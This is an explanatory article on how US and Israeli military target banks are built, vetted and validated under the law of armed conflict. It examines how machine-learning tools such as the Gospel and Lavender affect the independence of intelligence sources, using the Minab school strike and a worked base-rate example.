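# Military target banks: how targets are validated and what machine learning changes

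## What a target bank is and how a target gets from it to a strike

A target bank is a standing database of places and people that a military has identified as possible targets before anyone decides to strike them. Each entry gives a location, describes what the place or person does for an enemy, and includes the intelligence behind that description. Armed forces fill their banks in peacetime, often over many years, and draw on them when a war starts. Israel's military drew on its bank when it began bombing Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, and American planners drew on theirs for the opening strikes of the war with Iran on 28 February 2026. One of the American strikes hit a girls' school in the town of Minab, according to preliminary findings reported in The Independent's *Old intelligence and AI?* (2026). Both militaries use machine learning to find new targets or to sort through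 the ones on file. Much of the argument about target banks today is about whether people can still check the entries properly at the speed software allows.

For a particular operation, planners choose entries from the bank and put them on a strike list in order of priority. An entry in the bank is not itself an order to attack. Staff also consult a no-strike list to learn which places to avoid. It registers places such as schools, hospitals and neutral countries' embassies, which the law or a commander's own rules protect unless they lose that protection, for instance because an enemy fights from them. *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the Joint Chiefs of Staff's targeting manual for all the American services, states that the no-strike list "is not a target list".

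*Futuristic Targeting is Already Here*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, distinguishes software that feeds suggestions into a target bank from autonomous weapons, which seek out and select targets without a human operator. Israel's Gospel and Lavender and the American Maven Smart System are the first kind, called decision-support systems. They find, rank or recommend targets and a person formally decides, though how much that person really decides is disputed.

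Militaries build target banks ahead of time mainly because the work is slow. A former Israeli military official told The Washington Post that the intelligence directorate had needed years to assemble its bank. Under American doctrine, analysts also study whole systems, such as an enemy's air defences or fuel supply, because a site makes little sense on its own. They ask how much each site contributes, what reserves the enemy holds and how fast it could repair the damage. Nobody can do that from scratch in the first hours of a war, so the regional commands keep target databases tied to their war plans. A commander sent to fight can then start with a list and perhaps with finished folders. Lowell reports in *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* that when the Iran war began, American planners had thousands of possible targets listed for its first phase.

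A former senior defence official told Lowell that specialised analysts designate a building years in advance, under layers of oversight, but that the entry might not be reviewed again until someone considers a strike.

The law of armed conflict determines whether a military may attack the targets in its bank. *Distinction* is the duty to direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives, though civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. A building counts as a *military objective* if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action, and if destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. *Proportionality* forbids an attack, even on a lawful objective, when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage. Under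 the rule of *precautions*, attackers must do what is feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and timing that spare civilians, and call the attack off if the target turns out to be civilian. The Washington Post noted that the treaties, which Israel has only partially ratified, do not mention artificial intelligence. All these tests apply to the facts at the time of the attack. A record in a bank describes the facts as somebody saw them earlier, so it can support the legal judgement but cannot settle it.

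### One building, from first sighting to damage assessment

The American rules are public in enough detail to follow an invented building through them. The contents of the record come from the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016), though later editions may differ. Most of the later steps come from the 2018 manual. When the standards became public, *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) highlighted a warning in bold type that careless work on targets can, in extreme cases, have "negative strategic repercussions".

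Suppose that an imagery analyst, going through satellite pictures of a country that her government might one day fight, notices army lorries backing up to a warehouse outside a small town, week after week. An intelligence organisation with the authority to write such records, the "responsible producer", gives the warehouse an identifier and enters its position and function in the national database. Targeting staff at the military command for that region then nominate it for further work, open an electronic folder and fill in the remaining fields. After some months the record might look like this:

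| Field | The warehouse's entry | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A number for the site, with a suffix for this facility | Responsible producer |
| Location | Coordinates of the building's centre, taken from imagery; 4 km north-east of the town | Responsible producer |
| Function | Category code for ammunition storage | Responsible producer |
| Description | One storey, steel roof, 60 by 25 metres, loading bay on the west side | Responsible producer; the command adds to it |
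| Significance | One of three depots that supply air-defence units in the south | Command |
| Detailed function | Dual use: missiles in the northern half, a farm cooperative's grain in the southern half | Command |
| Expected result of a strike | Units run short within a week; the army needs a month to replace the depot | Command |
| Civilian concerns | Clinic 150 metres to the east; houses to the south | Command and intelligence agencies |
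| Intelligence cost | A strike would end radio traffic that an agency listens to | Intelligence agencies |
| Sources | Two imagery reports, one intercepted call | Command and intelligence agencies |

Every written remark also carries a date and a confidence level. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call the date the "date of last information", but they explain it as the day someone created or revised the remark, so a recent date doesn't necessarily mean that anyone has looked at the building recently. Analysts have to choose the confidence level by hand, and if they forget, the system fills in "Truth Cannot Be Judged".

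In the entry on civilian concerns, staff name the protected sites near the target and describe its surroundings. If they have found nothing, they must at least record that they have identified nothing so far. The entry holds no casualty figure because planners can't estimate how many people an attack might kill until they know which weapon they would use.

Intelligence agencies may next vet the target to check that the intelligence behind it is accurate and current. The 2016 standards required vetting for most targets, except units, personnel and equipment that plainly serve a military function. The 2018 manual made it optional. Because vetting every target would overstretch the agencies, a commander asks for it when staff could easily mistake what a target is, or when the target may also have a civilian use, such as a warehouse half full of grain.

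The next step is validation, in which an authorised officer takes legal advice and decides whether the proposed target is lawful and serves the operation. If the officer validates the warehouse, it moves from being a candidate to one of two lists, depending on whether the officer attaches restrictions, such as a ban on cluster munitions. Its record now also shows who validated it, in which forum, for which command and when. The warehouse may stay on the list for years.

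Once a war starts, the commanders of the air, land and naval forces nominate targets from those two lists for a set period. Staff merge the nominations into a single draft in order of priority and draw a line where they expect aircraft and munitions to run out. For the warehouse, specialists work out which weapon to use and where it should land, and trained staff estimate the harm it would do to civilians. The commander of the whole operation approves, changes or rejects the draft, and the approved version is the strike list. If the expected civilian harm exceeds the limits for that theatre, the decision goes to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

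The unit that will carry out the attack receives its orders and plans the mission. The Joint Chiefs of Staff still want staff at this stage to "confirm, verify, and validate previous decisions", and to change or cancel the attack where necessary. This is the last chance to find out whether the target has changed, for example whether the army moved its missiles out last month.

After the strike, analysts assess the damage. The folder may contain a list of what they need to know about the site before and after an attack. They report the result and, if the warehouse still works as a depot, recommend striking it again. The estimate that the army needs a month to replace the warehouse helps them decide when another attack might be needed.

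Some targets never pass through the bank. A missile launcher that nobody knew about may appear on a road and drive off within the hour, so staff have to identify it, validate it and order the attack before it leaves. The same general standards apply, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that staff may describe such a target in less detail than one from a planned list.

### Buildings and people

The American standards divide targets into facilities, individuals, equipment, organisations and "virtual" targets such as websites and financial accounts. Most of the controversy concerns facilities and individuals, and the two kinds of record are prone to different errors.

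A building's coordinates remain correct for decades, but its use can change completely, and an analyst who checks only the position will miss that change. A person moves, so an address or telephone number helps planners find him but doesn't tell them where he is today, and the telephone may now belong to his brother. Targeting staff use "dwell time" to mean the period for which they expect a target to stay in one place. Their description of an individual may rely on his habits as much as his appearance. His status can also change if he leaves an armed group, or he may never have fought for it.

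The Joint Chiefs of Staff also set different rules for records on buildings and records on people. The responsible producer controls the core record of a building, whereas whoever creates a record on a person owns it and has to keep it up to date. Staff must complete an estimate of civilian harm before attacking a building. The standards do not require one for an individual, although staff in the field often make one before they use force. Presumably the requirement differs because the danger to bystanders in a strike on a person depends on where he is at that moment, such as alone in a car or at home with his family. If so, staff make more of the judgement about civilians in the last hours before a strike when the target is a person.

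### The Israeli and American banks

Unit 8200, the signals intelligence division of the Israeli military, long kept a target bank that listed people as well as Hamas and Hezbollah sites. The bank recorded coordinates down to a particular tunnel or floor of an apartment building. Three people familiar with the work told The Washington Post that analysts had to confirm each finding with at least two independent sources and continuously update the information. According to five people, a senior officer and a military lawyer had to validate a proposed target before it officially entered the bank. Most of these people spoke anonymously, and their account describes the procedure used before the Gaza war.

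Analysts search for evidence in "the pool", a shared store of military intelligence that Unit 8200 and the Mossad, Israel's foreign spy agency, set up after communication failures in the 2006 Lebanon war. Targets that pass the analysts' checks go into the bank, which is separate from the pool.

War empties a target bank quickly. Israel struck more than 11,000 targets in Gaza between 7 October and 2 November 2023, or roughly 400 a day, according to Jerusalem Post figures cited by The Cipher Brief. Two people familiar with the operation told The Washington Post that when the bank ran low, the military used the Gospel to refill it. In response to criticism of such tools, the military says they have made a human-led process more accurate and reduced harm to civilians. An Israeli intelligence official said an officer must sign off on any recommendation.

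Several agencies and commands maintain the American bank. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's own intelligence agency, manages the underlying database, which in the 2016 standards was the Modernized Integrated Database. Each site has a "basic encyclopedia" number. The Independent reported that military agencies and commands are responsible for maintaining the intelligence behind each number. For Iran, that command is Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, also helps to produce targets. The former official told Lowell that planners can generate lists from the database in the Maven Smart System.

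According to the Post, the Israeli bank held only targets that had already been validated. The American database is much broader. It holds records at every stage of development, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff tell staff to create records in it for many of the protected sites they come across. Their sample target folder also cites the identification numbers of the nearest telecommunications exchange and transformer station on file to describe where the target is and where it probably gets its power. Having a number therefore doesn't mean that a site has been marked for attack.

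The numbering also separates an installation, such as a naval base, from the facilities inside it, and staff select and validate the facilities one by one. This matters when part of a base changes use. Staff who spot an error in a building's core record usually cannot correct it themselves, so they send a change request to the responsible producer. The old description stays on file until someone notices the change on the ground and sends a request.

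## What the senior officer and the legal adviser check

The officer who validates a target has probably never seen it. Analysts wrote the record, sometimes years earlier, and the officer and the legal adviser work from the file. Between them they have five questions to answer:

1. Is this object or person a lawful target?
2. What is the evidence, and how sure are the analysts of it?
3. How recent is the evidence, and could the place or person have changed since?
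4. Who may approve the target, and with what restrictions?
5. What must someone decide again before the strike?

Whether a warehouse is a lawful target depends on what the enemy keeps inside it, so the legal judgment relies on evidence about its contents. In *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL*, Voss (2025) argues that commanders and lawyers need to understand how analysts reached a conclusion before they rely on it. IHL is international humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict. Voss, an intelligence officer in the US Air Force Reserve, recommends that they ask what tends to go wrong with that type of intelligence, how accurate this particular item is, what else might explain it and what further intelligence could disprove it.

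A senior officer tests the evidence by considering its limits and what else could explain it, which takes more than checking that staff have filled in every field. A satellite picture captures a single moment and can't show the inside of a building. An intercepted call reveals at most what the speaker believed. Army lorries at a loading bay might be delivering missiles or collecting flour, and a man who often telephones a militant might be his comrade or his brother-in-law.

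### Two accounts of the Israeli procedure

There are two public accounts of how Israel's military answers these questions, and they differ on the lawyer's role. Five people told The Washington Post in 2024 that a military lawyer helped to validate each target before it entered the bank. The Israel Defense Forces give their own account on a web page about data technology, which they published in June 2024 and last updated on 19 October 2026 (IDF, 2024).

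According to the Israeli military's summary, a standing procedure of its Intelligence Directorate binds every Israeli intelligence officer. A trained and authorised analyst identifies the target, and an authorised intelligence officer has to approve it. Staff from several professions then give their views on the proposal. An operational commander, not the intelligence officers who identify targets, decides whether to strike. Staff must weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage for each strike separately, never for a whole category of targets.

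The same rules apply when software helps find the target. According to the IDF, the Gospel and Lavender only direct an analyst's attention to information that may be relevant. It says that a suggestion from the Gospel can't be the sole basis for a target, and that a person's presence in Lavender doesn't by itself make that person a target. The IDF calls reports that the systems choose targets autonomously, or that it uses them in breach of international law, "completely false".

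| | The Washington Post's sources | IDF |
|---|---|---|
| Who examines the intelligence | An analyst | A trained and authorised analyst |
| Who approves the target | A senior officer and a military lawyer, before it enters the bank | An authorised intelligence officer |
| Where the law comes in | The lawyer helps to validate each entry | The procedure contains the legal definitions, and the commander weighs "legal considerations" |
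| How many sources | At least two, independent of each other | No number |
| How often to renew an entry | Continuously | No interval or expiry date |
| Who decides to strike | A commander | An operational commander |

In both accounts, a person examines the intelligence, someone with more authority approves the result, and a commander decides separately whether to attack. But the IDF doesn't mention a lawyer at any particular step. It also doesn't specify the approving officer's rank, how certain that officer must be, or what happens to an approval as it ages. An analyst who receives a suggestion from the Gospel must examine the sources behind it, but must consult others only "to the extent additional sources are relevant".

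These omissions don't prove that the military dropped the lawyer. The Post's sources were describing how targets entered the bank before the Gaza war, while the IDF describes its general rules and doesn't mention a bank. Other evidence also places lawyers somewhere in the process. Elliott's *Expedient or Reckless?* cites two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, who say that legal advisers and more senior intelligence officers receive the software's recommendations in a "target room". Mimran, a former legal adviser to the Israeli military, adds that the lawyers and the commander sometimes reject a proposal and send it back.

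The lawyer's position still matters. If a lawyer reads every entry before it goes into the bank, somebody outside the intelligence staff has looked at the evidence while there was time to ask for more. If an intelligence officer alone approves it, the first outsider to read the file may do so on the day of the strike. (Soldiers have described looser practice than either account during the Gaza war.)

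### Vetting and validation in the American system

American rules separate vetting, which checks whether a target's record is accurate, from validation, which checks whether the commander may and should act on it. In their 2016 standards, the Joint Chiefs of Staff called vetting an intelligence function and validation "an operations and legal function". The Pentagon may have newer, unreleased editions.

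A regional command submits targets for vetting in batches of about twenty. Four agencies review each batch: the Central Intelligence Agency, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the National Security Agency. They normally have ten working days to reply, but a command that can show why it needs an answer sooner may ask for one within 48 hours. The agencies check nine parts of the record, including its sources and the target's identity, location, function and significance. Each agency votes only on what its own kind of intelligence can support.

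An agency can concur, concur with comments, disagree and give its reasons, or abstain because it lacks relevant expertise or intelligence. For the invented warehouse, the imagery agency might concur because it can see the lorries, and the National Security Agency because it has the intercepted call. If the other two abstained, a validating officer who glanced at the result would see no objections, even though only half the agencies had confirmed anything. If an agency doesn't answer, staff must not record an abstention and must tell the validating officer that the vote is missing.

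If the agencies vote against a target, the commander still has the authority to engage it, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2018 targeting manual. The agencies tell the commander how uncertain the intelligence is, but they don't share responsibility for the risk.

In the American procedure, the commander of the operation validates targets or delegates the task to a general or admiral. A legal adviser recommends whether the target is valid under the law of war and which restrictions it needs. For the warehouse, one restriction might be a ban on attacks during the harvest, when the cooperative's workers are inside. Staff must record who imposed a restriction, why, for how long and who may lift it. The Post wrote that an officer and a lawyer "validated" each entry under the Israeli procedure, which could mean that they decided jointly or that the lawyer only advised, as in the American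 one.

The division between intelligence and operations staff is less strict in practice than the definitions suggest, since the 2016 standards let some commands run validation through their intelligence staff. Elliott, a war crimes researcher who served in the Australian infantry, thinks the division is an important safeguard because it stops the people who carry out strikes from also deciding whom to strike. Cox, a former American military lawyer, disagreed in a comment under the article, writing that intelligence and operations staff work side by side for good reason and that separating them would lead to missed opportunities and more danger to civilians. Both could be right, since staff who work side by side can still need someone who did not build the file to approve it.

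American officers validate a target twice, first for planning, when they approve it for one of the standing lists, and again for engagement, when the commander approves the strike list. The Joint Chiefs of Staff separate the two steps because conditions around a target keep changing, and they don't want planners to drop a lawful target over a problem that may be gone by the time of the attack.

An approval can also expire. Each command has to set an intelligence cut-off date, which limits how old the information behind a listed target may be. When a target passes that limit, staff must notify the validating officer and take it off the list. It should then go through vetting and validation again before it returns. The general rules set no maximum age, so if a command chose a long limit, few targets would expire even though the information behind many of them was old.

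Before the limit is reached, staff are supposed to monitor each target continually, but the agencies vet it again only if someone has observed a significant change in what it does. A change that nobody observes therefore doesn't lead to new vetting. An officer who wants to know how recent the evidence is has to find the dates of the photographs and reports themselves rather than rely on the date beside a remark.

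Commanders may also adapt these steps when time is short. The 2016 standards allow a shortened process as long as an authorised officer still adds the targets to the lists.

### What the law requires when there is doubt

The rule of precautions, in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I (a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions), requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target. Neither Israel nor the United States has ratified the protocol, but Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the Minab strike, treats the article as customary law that binds them anyway. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026), a statement on the same strike, also relies on customary law for the duties to verify targets and to cancel attacks.

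Because Article 57 covers people who plan attacks as well as those who order them, it applies to work on a target bank long before a war. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the Geneva Conventions, published a commentary on the treaty in 1987. In a passage that Voss quotes, the commentary says that a commander can't know every target personally and has to rely on what others report. But it says the commander should call for more information "even if there is only slight doubt" and make "a serious check of its accuracy".

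The treaty has separate rules for doubt about people and about objects. Under Article 50, attackers must treat a person as a civilian if they are unsure whether that person is one. Under Article 52, if they are unsure whether the enemy is using a normally civilian object, such as a house, school or place of worship, for military action, they must presume that it is not. This presumption does not cover a purpose-built barracks, and lawyers could disagree about whether it covers a warehouse.

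Both rules apply only when somebody is in doubt. Just Security points out that a working primary school with pupils inside is not an ambiguous case. That is true for anyone standing at the gate, but an officer whose file lists the building as part of a naval base might be just as sure that it is a military target. The presumption would not protect the school if everyone reviewing the file believed the mistake.

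The treaty also doesn't give a figure for how certain an attacker must be. In guidance for the Red Cross committee in 2009, which Voss also quotes, the lawyer Nils Melzer wrote that attackers need as much certainty as they can reasonably achieve in the circumstances, but need not meet the standard of a criminal trial. Experts at a meeting on proportionality couldn't agree on a standard for judging a commander's decision, although every proposal included the word "reasonable", "honest" or both.

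In July 2023, the US Defense Department changed its position on doubt about whether a target is military. Earlier editions of its Law of War Manual stated that customary law contained no presumption of civilian status. In the revised manual, the department told commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. It did not say how strong that information must be, so even an old database entry could count.

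Lawyers disagree about whether an attacker who checked a target and was still wrong has broken the law. On one view, the target must actually be a military objective, so anyone who attacks a school has broken the rule of distinction, whatever they believed. The United States accepts a reasonable belief held in good faith. Just Security describes both positions and concludes that the American one depends on whether the belief was reasonable. A sincere belief that resulted from negligence would not make the strike lawful, though it might reduce an individual's guilt. Validation records matter a great deal under that test, since they may be the only evidence of what the officer asked and was told.

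Israel's most important domestic ruling on attacks against individuals is *Public Committee against Torture in Israel v. Government of Israel*, which the Supreme Court decided in December 2006. The court refused the petitioners' request to ban all targeted killings and held that the lawfulness of each one depended on its circumstances. The army bore a heavy burden of proof and needed thoroughly verified information about who the person was and what he was doing. If there was doubt, it had to verify carefully before attacking. It also had to use a less harmful method, such as arrest, where it could. An independent investigation had to follow each attack.

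The court treated militants as civilians who lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. Someone who joined an armed organisation and carried out a chain of attacks for it did not regain that protection during the short rests between attacks. In its published procedure, the IDF lists direct participation and membership of an organised armed group, such as Hamas's military wing, as separate grounds for attacking a person. An officer needs different evidence for each. Participation depends on what a person does, while an analyst can try to infer membership from his contacts and from captured files that name him, though he may have left the group since those files were compiled.

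### "Feasible" for a building and for a moving launcher

When Britain ratified the protocol, it declared that it understood "feasible" to mean practicable or practically possible, taking into account all the circumstances at the time, humanitarian as well as military. An attacker's duties therefore depend heavily on the target.

The warehouse is about the easiest case. It can't move, and the army has had its coordinates for years. Before the attack, staff could order a new satellite picture, compare it with the old ones, look up the address on a public map and ask an agency whether the missiles are still there, all without physical risk to anyone. A Just Security analysis applies this reasoning to Minab, where the database entry was years out of date. It concludes that relying on such an old record is hard to reconcile with doing everything feasible, because the site was fixed, the Americans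 could freely observe it, and unclassified imagery showed that it had been converted into a school.

A government that chooses when to start a war can also choose how long its staff have to check targets, and can begin with fewer of them. If a planner argues that the warehouse is one of thousands of targets and that staff can't re-examine them all on the eve of war, the argument is therefore weaker than it would be for a country under surprise attack. A committee that reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the UN war crimes tribunal wrote, in a report that Voss cites, that a commander must set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating information on potential targets. On that reasoning, part of the duty arises before the eve of war, and a commander who neglected the system can't use its poor state to argue that checking wasn't feasible.

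Suppose a drone crew sees a missile launcher pull out from under a bridge. The launcher may fire within minutes, and the crew will lose it if they wait for even an expedited vote from the agencies. They can still keep the camera on it, compare its shape with known launchers, look for people nearby and ask whether any friendly or civilian vehicle should be on that road. If they remain unsure, they can hold fire, but the launcher may then kill somebody. The certainty they can reasonably reach is lower than for the warehouse.

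The estimate of civilian harm is also shorter. Cox, the former military lawyer, explained that the formal American method applies only to deliberate, planned targets. For a fleeting target, someone in the field makes a reduced estimate, and for an attack in defence of troops, the rules require no formal estimate. The law of armed conflict still applies in each case.

The crew targeting the launcher have less evidence than the planner targeting the warehouse, but they can see their target now, while the planner's information may be a year old. Urgency justifies a shorter check only if it is real. Elliott doubts that many of the sites Israel struck in the first week of the Gaza war were urgent, since Israel had no troops in Gaza on 8 October and the main threat came from rockets. If he is right, the attackers had time for a fuller check and should have done one. How much checking is feasible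 depends on the target's state and the danger it poses, and a commander can't change that by calling a building in the target bank a fleeting target.

### What a lawyer can and cannot catch

A legal adviser is good at noticing when the file doesn't support the proposed attack. The file may show that a building belongs to the enemy's government without showing any military use. It may list a clinic next door when the plan includes no precaution for it. It may identify a man as a member of an organisation that has both fighters and clerks without showing which he is. Cox, who took part in thousands of reviews, wrote that he had very often raised concerns that people without his training would have missed, and that on several occasions this averted an attack that would have killed or injured civilians.

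But the adviser applies the law to the facts in the file and seldom tests those facts. Suppose the army took its missiles out of the warehouse last month and the cooperative now uses the whole building for grain. The file still describes the building as "ammunition storage", the sources still support that description and the agencies' votes are still on record. A careful lawyer would advise that the building is a lawful target, which was correct before the missiles were moved, and more lawyers reading the same file would not find the error. Just Security similarly notes that a lawyer who relied on the outdated classification at Minab would not have found the underlying error.

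A lawyer can reduce the chance of a mistake by asking about the evidence. The lawyer can ask when the newest photograph was taken, whether an analyst chose the confidence level or the system filled it in, and whether "none identified" under civilian use means that someone looked and found no signs of it or that nobody searched. The lawyer depends on the intelligence staff to answer these questions honestly and perhaps to send a drone to look. Voss observes that legal scholars have written much more about how certain a commander must be than about how anyone becomes that certain.

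A shortage of time limits even the checks that lawyers do well. Mimran indicated to Elliott's readers that a rotating staff of at most 50 lawyers was a close estimate for Israel's Southern Command, which was responsible for the war in Gaza. Elliott guessed that about ten of them might have been reviewing targets at any one time in the first week. The Israeli air force announced strikes on 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. At that rate, ten lawyers would each have had about 17 minutes per target. Elliott found it implausible that they could review targets diligently at that speed.

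The calculation relies on a guess about staffing and assumes that a lawyer read every file during those hours. Cox answered that no rule requires a lawyer to review every file. He considered it good practice when staff have time, and preferred commanders who had enough legal training to bring their doubts to him. Lawyers may also have reviewed many of the Israeli targets when they first entered the bank. For those targets, the remaining work was to check whether anything had changed and to judge the harm to whoever was there that day.

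## What a second source adds, and when it adds little

A lawyer who has 17 minutes to review a target file can at least see how many sources it cites. A second source makes the file look stronger, but it adds less if both sources could be wrong for the same reason.

The Washington Post reported two separate Israeli rules about sources. The target bank required at least two independent sources and continuous updating. The other rule applied to Lavender, which reportedly scores people by how likely they are to belong to a militant group. Two people said analysts needed two pieces of human-derived intelligence to validate a Lavender prediction, until the military cut the number to one at the start of the Gaza war.

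The rule for the target bank required independent sources, but nothing in the Post's account limits what kind they could be, so a satellite picture and an intercepted call would do. The rule for Lavender required human-derived evidence, but the Post doesn't mention independence, so two statements by the same informant would count as two pieces of intelligence. "Human-derived" is ambiguous. It could mean information from a person, such as an informant or a prisoner, or anything produced by a human analyst rather than an algorithm. An intercepted call that an analyst had listened to would count only on the wider reading. As the Post describes them, only the bank rule required anyone to keep the evidence up to date.

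Neither the IDF's public page nor the law of armed conflict specifies how many sources a target needs. The committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the ICTY, the UN war crimes tribunal, described the duty to verify targets as "high but not absolute". It thought that commanders and aircrew must have some discretion over which available resources to use. One clear source might satisfy that duty when three weak ones might not.

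### What one flag and two flags are worth

Suppose that 10,000 adults live in a town and 200 of them, or 2%, are fighters. Software that analyses phone records flags 90% of the fighters and 10% of the civilians. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

The software flags 180 of the 200 fighters and 980 of the 9,800 civilians, or 1,160 people in all. If an analyst picks one of them at random, the chance of picking a fighter is 180 divided by 1,160, or 16%. The software's false positive rate, the share of civilians it flags, is 10%. But its false discovery rate, the share of flagged people who are civilians, is 84%, because the town has 49 civilians for every fighter.

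If a network of informants is exactly as accurate as the software and its mistakes are unrelated to the software's, the informants will name 162 of the 180 fighters already flagged (90%) and 98 of the 980 civilians already flagged (10%). Both sources have then flagged 260 people, of whom 162 are fighters, so the chance that a flagged person is a fighter rises to 62%.

Finally, suppose that half the time the informants' handlers have seen the software's result and repeat it. Of the 180 flagged fighters, they repeat the flag for 90 and properly check the other 90, of whom they name 81, so 171 fighters have two flags. Of the 980 flagged civilians, they repeat the flag for 490 and name 49 of the other 490, so 539 civilians have two flags. A person with two flags now has a 171 in 710, or 24%, chance of being a fighter.

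| Evidence | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Chance that a flagged person is a fighter |
|---|---|---|---|
| One source | 180 | 980 | 16% |
| Two independent sources | 162 | 98 | 62% |
| Two sources, one copying the other in a tenth of cases | 164 | 186 | 47% |
| Two sources, one copying the other in half of cases | 171 | 539 | 24% |
| Two sources, one always copying the other | 180 | 980 | 16% |

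Even a little copying between sources greatly reduces what the second one adds. A file would cite two sources in each of the last four rows, so a reviewer who only counted sources couldn't tell which of those rows applied.

The same calculation is shorter in odds. Before any flag, the odds that a random person is a fighter are 1 to 49. A flag is nine times as common among fighters as among civilians, so it raises the odds to 9 to 49. An independent second flag multiplies them by nine again, to 81 to 49, which is a probability of 62%. If half of the second source's results are copied from the first, its flag multiplies the odds by only about 1.7. A source that flags fighters and civilians equally often leaves the odds unchanged, even if it is fully independent.

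Even with two independent sources, 98 of the 260 people flagged are civilians. A third source of the same quality would raise the chance that a flagged person is a fighter to 94%, but all three would agree on only 146 of the 200 fighters. A commander who insists on more confirmation will therefore miss more fighters and wait longer for the evidence.

Some of the model's omissions make it too pessimistic. Analysts rarely start with a whole town. If they look only at men they already have good reason to suspect, and half of those men are fighters, a man flagged once has a 90% chance of being a fighter. They can't then count the original reason for suspicion as a second source, because the starting figure of one half already includes it. Real evidence also varies in strength. A captured membership card with a photograph is far stronger evidence than a habit of telephoning militants.

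Other omissions make the calculation too optimistic. Two sources can make the same mistake without either copying the other. A doctor who treats wounded fighters telephones them and visits their homes, so the software and a neighbour might both mistake him for a fighter. If both sources wrongly flagged the same 980 civilians, but their failures to spot fighters remained unrelated, a person flagged by both would have a 14% chance of being a fighter. That is slightly worse than with one flag, because the second source would miss 18 of the fighters the first had flagged and clear none of the civilians.

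The model also assumes that the analyst consults one further source and accepts its answer. An analyst under pressure may keep looking until something agrees. If he can try ten independent sources, each of which misidentifies 10% of civilians as fighters, the chance that at least one wrongly confirms a given civilian is 65%. Most of the civilians flagged by the software would then pass a two-source rule, and about 22% of the people who passed would be fighters. A rule that counts confirmations should also require analysts to report the sources that disagreed or found nothing.

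Finally, an attacker has to know more than whether a man belongs to an armed group. Two excellent sources might establish that he joined in 2019 but not whether he has since left, whether he is in the house tonight or who is there with him.

### How two sources become one

The simplest way for sources to lose their independence is for one to repeat another. Suppose an informant tells an allied intelligence service that the army stores missiles in the warehouse. The service passes this on to an American agency, which includes it in an assessment without naming the informant. A second agency cites the assessment. The allied service then reads the second agency's paper and concludes that somebody else has confirmed its informant's story. Intelligence analysts call this circular reporting. Carelessness about where a claim came from is enough to cause it, even if nobody lies. A shared store such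 as the Israeli pool helps analysts find evidence, but it could also make it easier to find the same evidence twice.

Different instruments can share a weakness too. An analyst might locate a militant's phone from the masts it connects to and then intercept a call made on it. These are good independent checks on where the phone is, but they locate the militant only if he is carrying it. If he has given it to his brother, both will lead to the brother. To check who is holding the phone, the analyst needs evidence that identifies the person, such as a recognisable voice or camera footage.

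The same can happen with the estimate of civilian harm. Two people told The Washington Post that in Gaza the Israeli military's software combined image recognition on drone footage with a count of smartphones connecting to mobile masts. The footage could miss people indoors, and the phone count could miss anyone without a working phone. The two should mostly correct each other, but a small child inside a house probably appears in neither, so agreement between them wouldn't show that no children were inside.

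Machine learning adds another way to count the same evidence twice. Suppose developers train a model on an old list of suspected fighters, and an analyst later checks one of its predictions against that list. A match shows only that the model reproduced the list. If a clerk had added someone by mistake, the model could repeat the error and the list would appear to confirm it.

A similar problem arises when the confirming evidence was one of the model's inputs. According to the Post, being named in Hamas files could raise a person's Lavender score. If an analyst then finds the man's name in those files, that doesn't confirm the score, because the files helped produce it. An intelligence officer also said that soldiers obtained real-time photographs of people in their homes and used facial recognition to compare them with images of Hamas members in the Lavender database. A match could help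 show that the man in the house was the man in the record, but not that the record was correct. The officer said that the matches appeared accurate, but that some soldiers worried that nobody was confirming whether the people were still active members.

The IDF says the Lavender database is regularly updated and its data verified. It doesn't describe how, so an outsider can't tell whether staff check entries against evidence the system hasn't already used.

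An analyst can spot double counting only by tracing each finding back to the original observation. That requires provenance, a record of where the finding came from and whether a person or a model produced it. A former senior Israeli military official told the Post that reports to senior leaders did not show whether intelligence came from analysts or AI systems. Individual analysts could click through to the underlying information, but another former official doubted that the people preparing the reports knew the difference.

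This matters particularly for the Gospel, because it uses estimates from other algorithms. If one of them detects signs of digging in satellite pictures, the Gospel may recommend the site partly for that reason. A commander who sees the recommendation and the digging listed separately, with no note of their origin, might reasonably take them for two independent sources.

### Whether a machine's output is a source

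On one view, a model's output is never a source. The IDF says that the Gospel and Lavender "do not generate new intelligence" that an analyst couldn't otherwise reach. They work on material that people have already gathered, assessed and categorised. If so, an analyst who has a suggestion from the Gospel and the intercepted call it was based on has one source, the call, and still needs another.

The opposing view is that a model can find something nobody knew. The Post described an algorithm that searched thousands of satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide the digging when it buried rockets. The photographs were already on file, but if no one had noticed the fabric, finding it gave the analysts new information. Imagery analysts also make findings from existing photographs, and nobody dismisses those findings for that reason. The IDF's statement is compatible with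 this view, since an analyst with enough time could have found the fabric too.

An imagery analyst interprets a source and isn't an additional one. If two analysts study the same photograph and agree, it's less likely that one of them misread it, but no less likely that the picture is a year old or that the fabric in it covers a farmer's irrigation pipe. A model's output is best treated the same way, as another reading of the evidence rather than a new observation.

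How well a model guards against an analyst's mistakes depends on how its developers built it. RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI*, a commentary from the British defence think tank, reported that the Israeli military's stated goal was a "complete match" between the Gospel's recommendation and a human analyst's before a strike. A former military official told the Post that the project was training AI to imitate the targeting officer's work. A model trained this way will tend to repeat officers' habitual mistakes, so its match with an officer is weaker evidence than agreement between two people who learned the work separately. The match is even weaker evidence if the analyst sees the machine's answer before forming his own.

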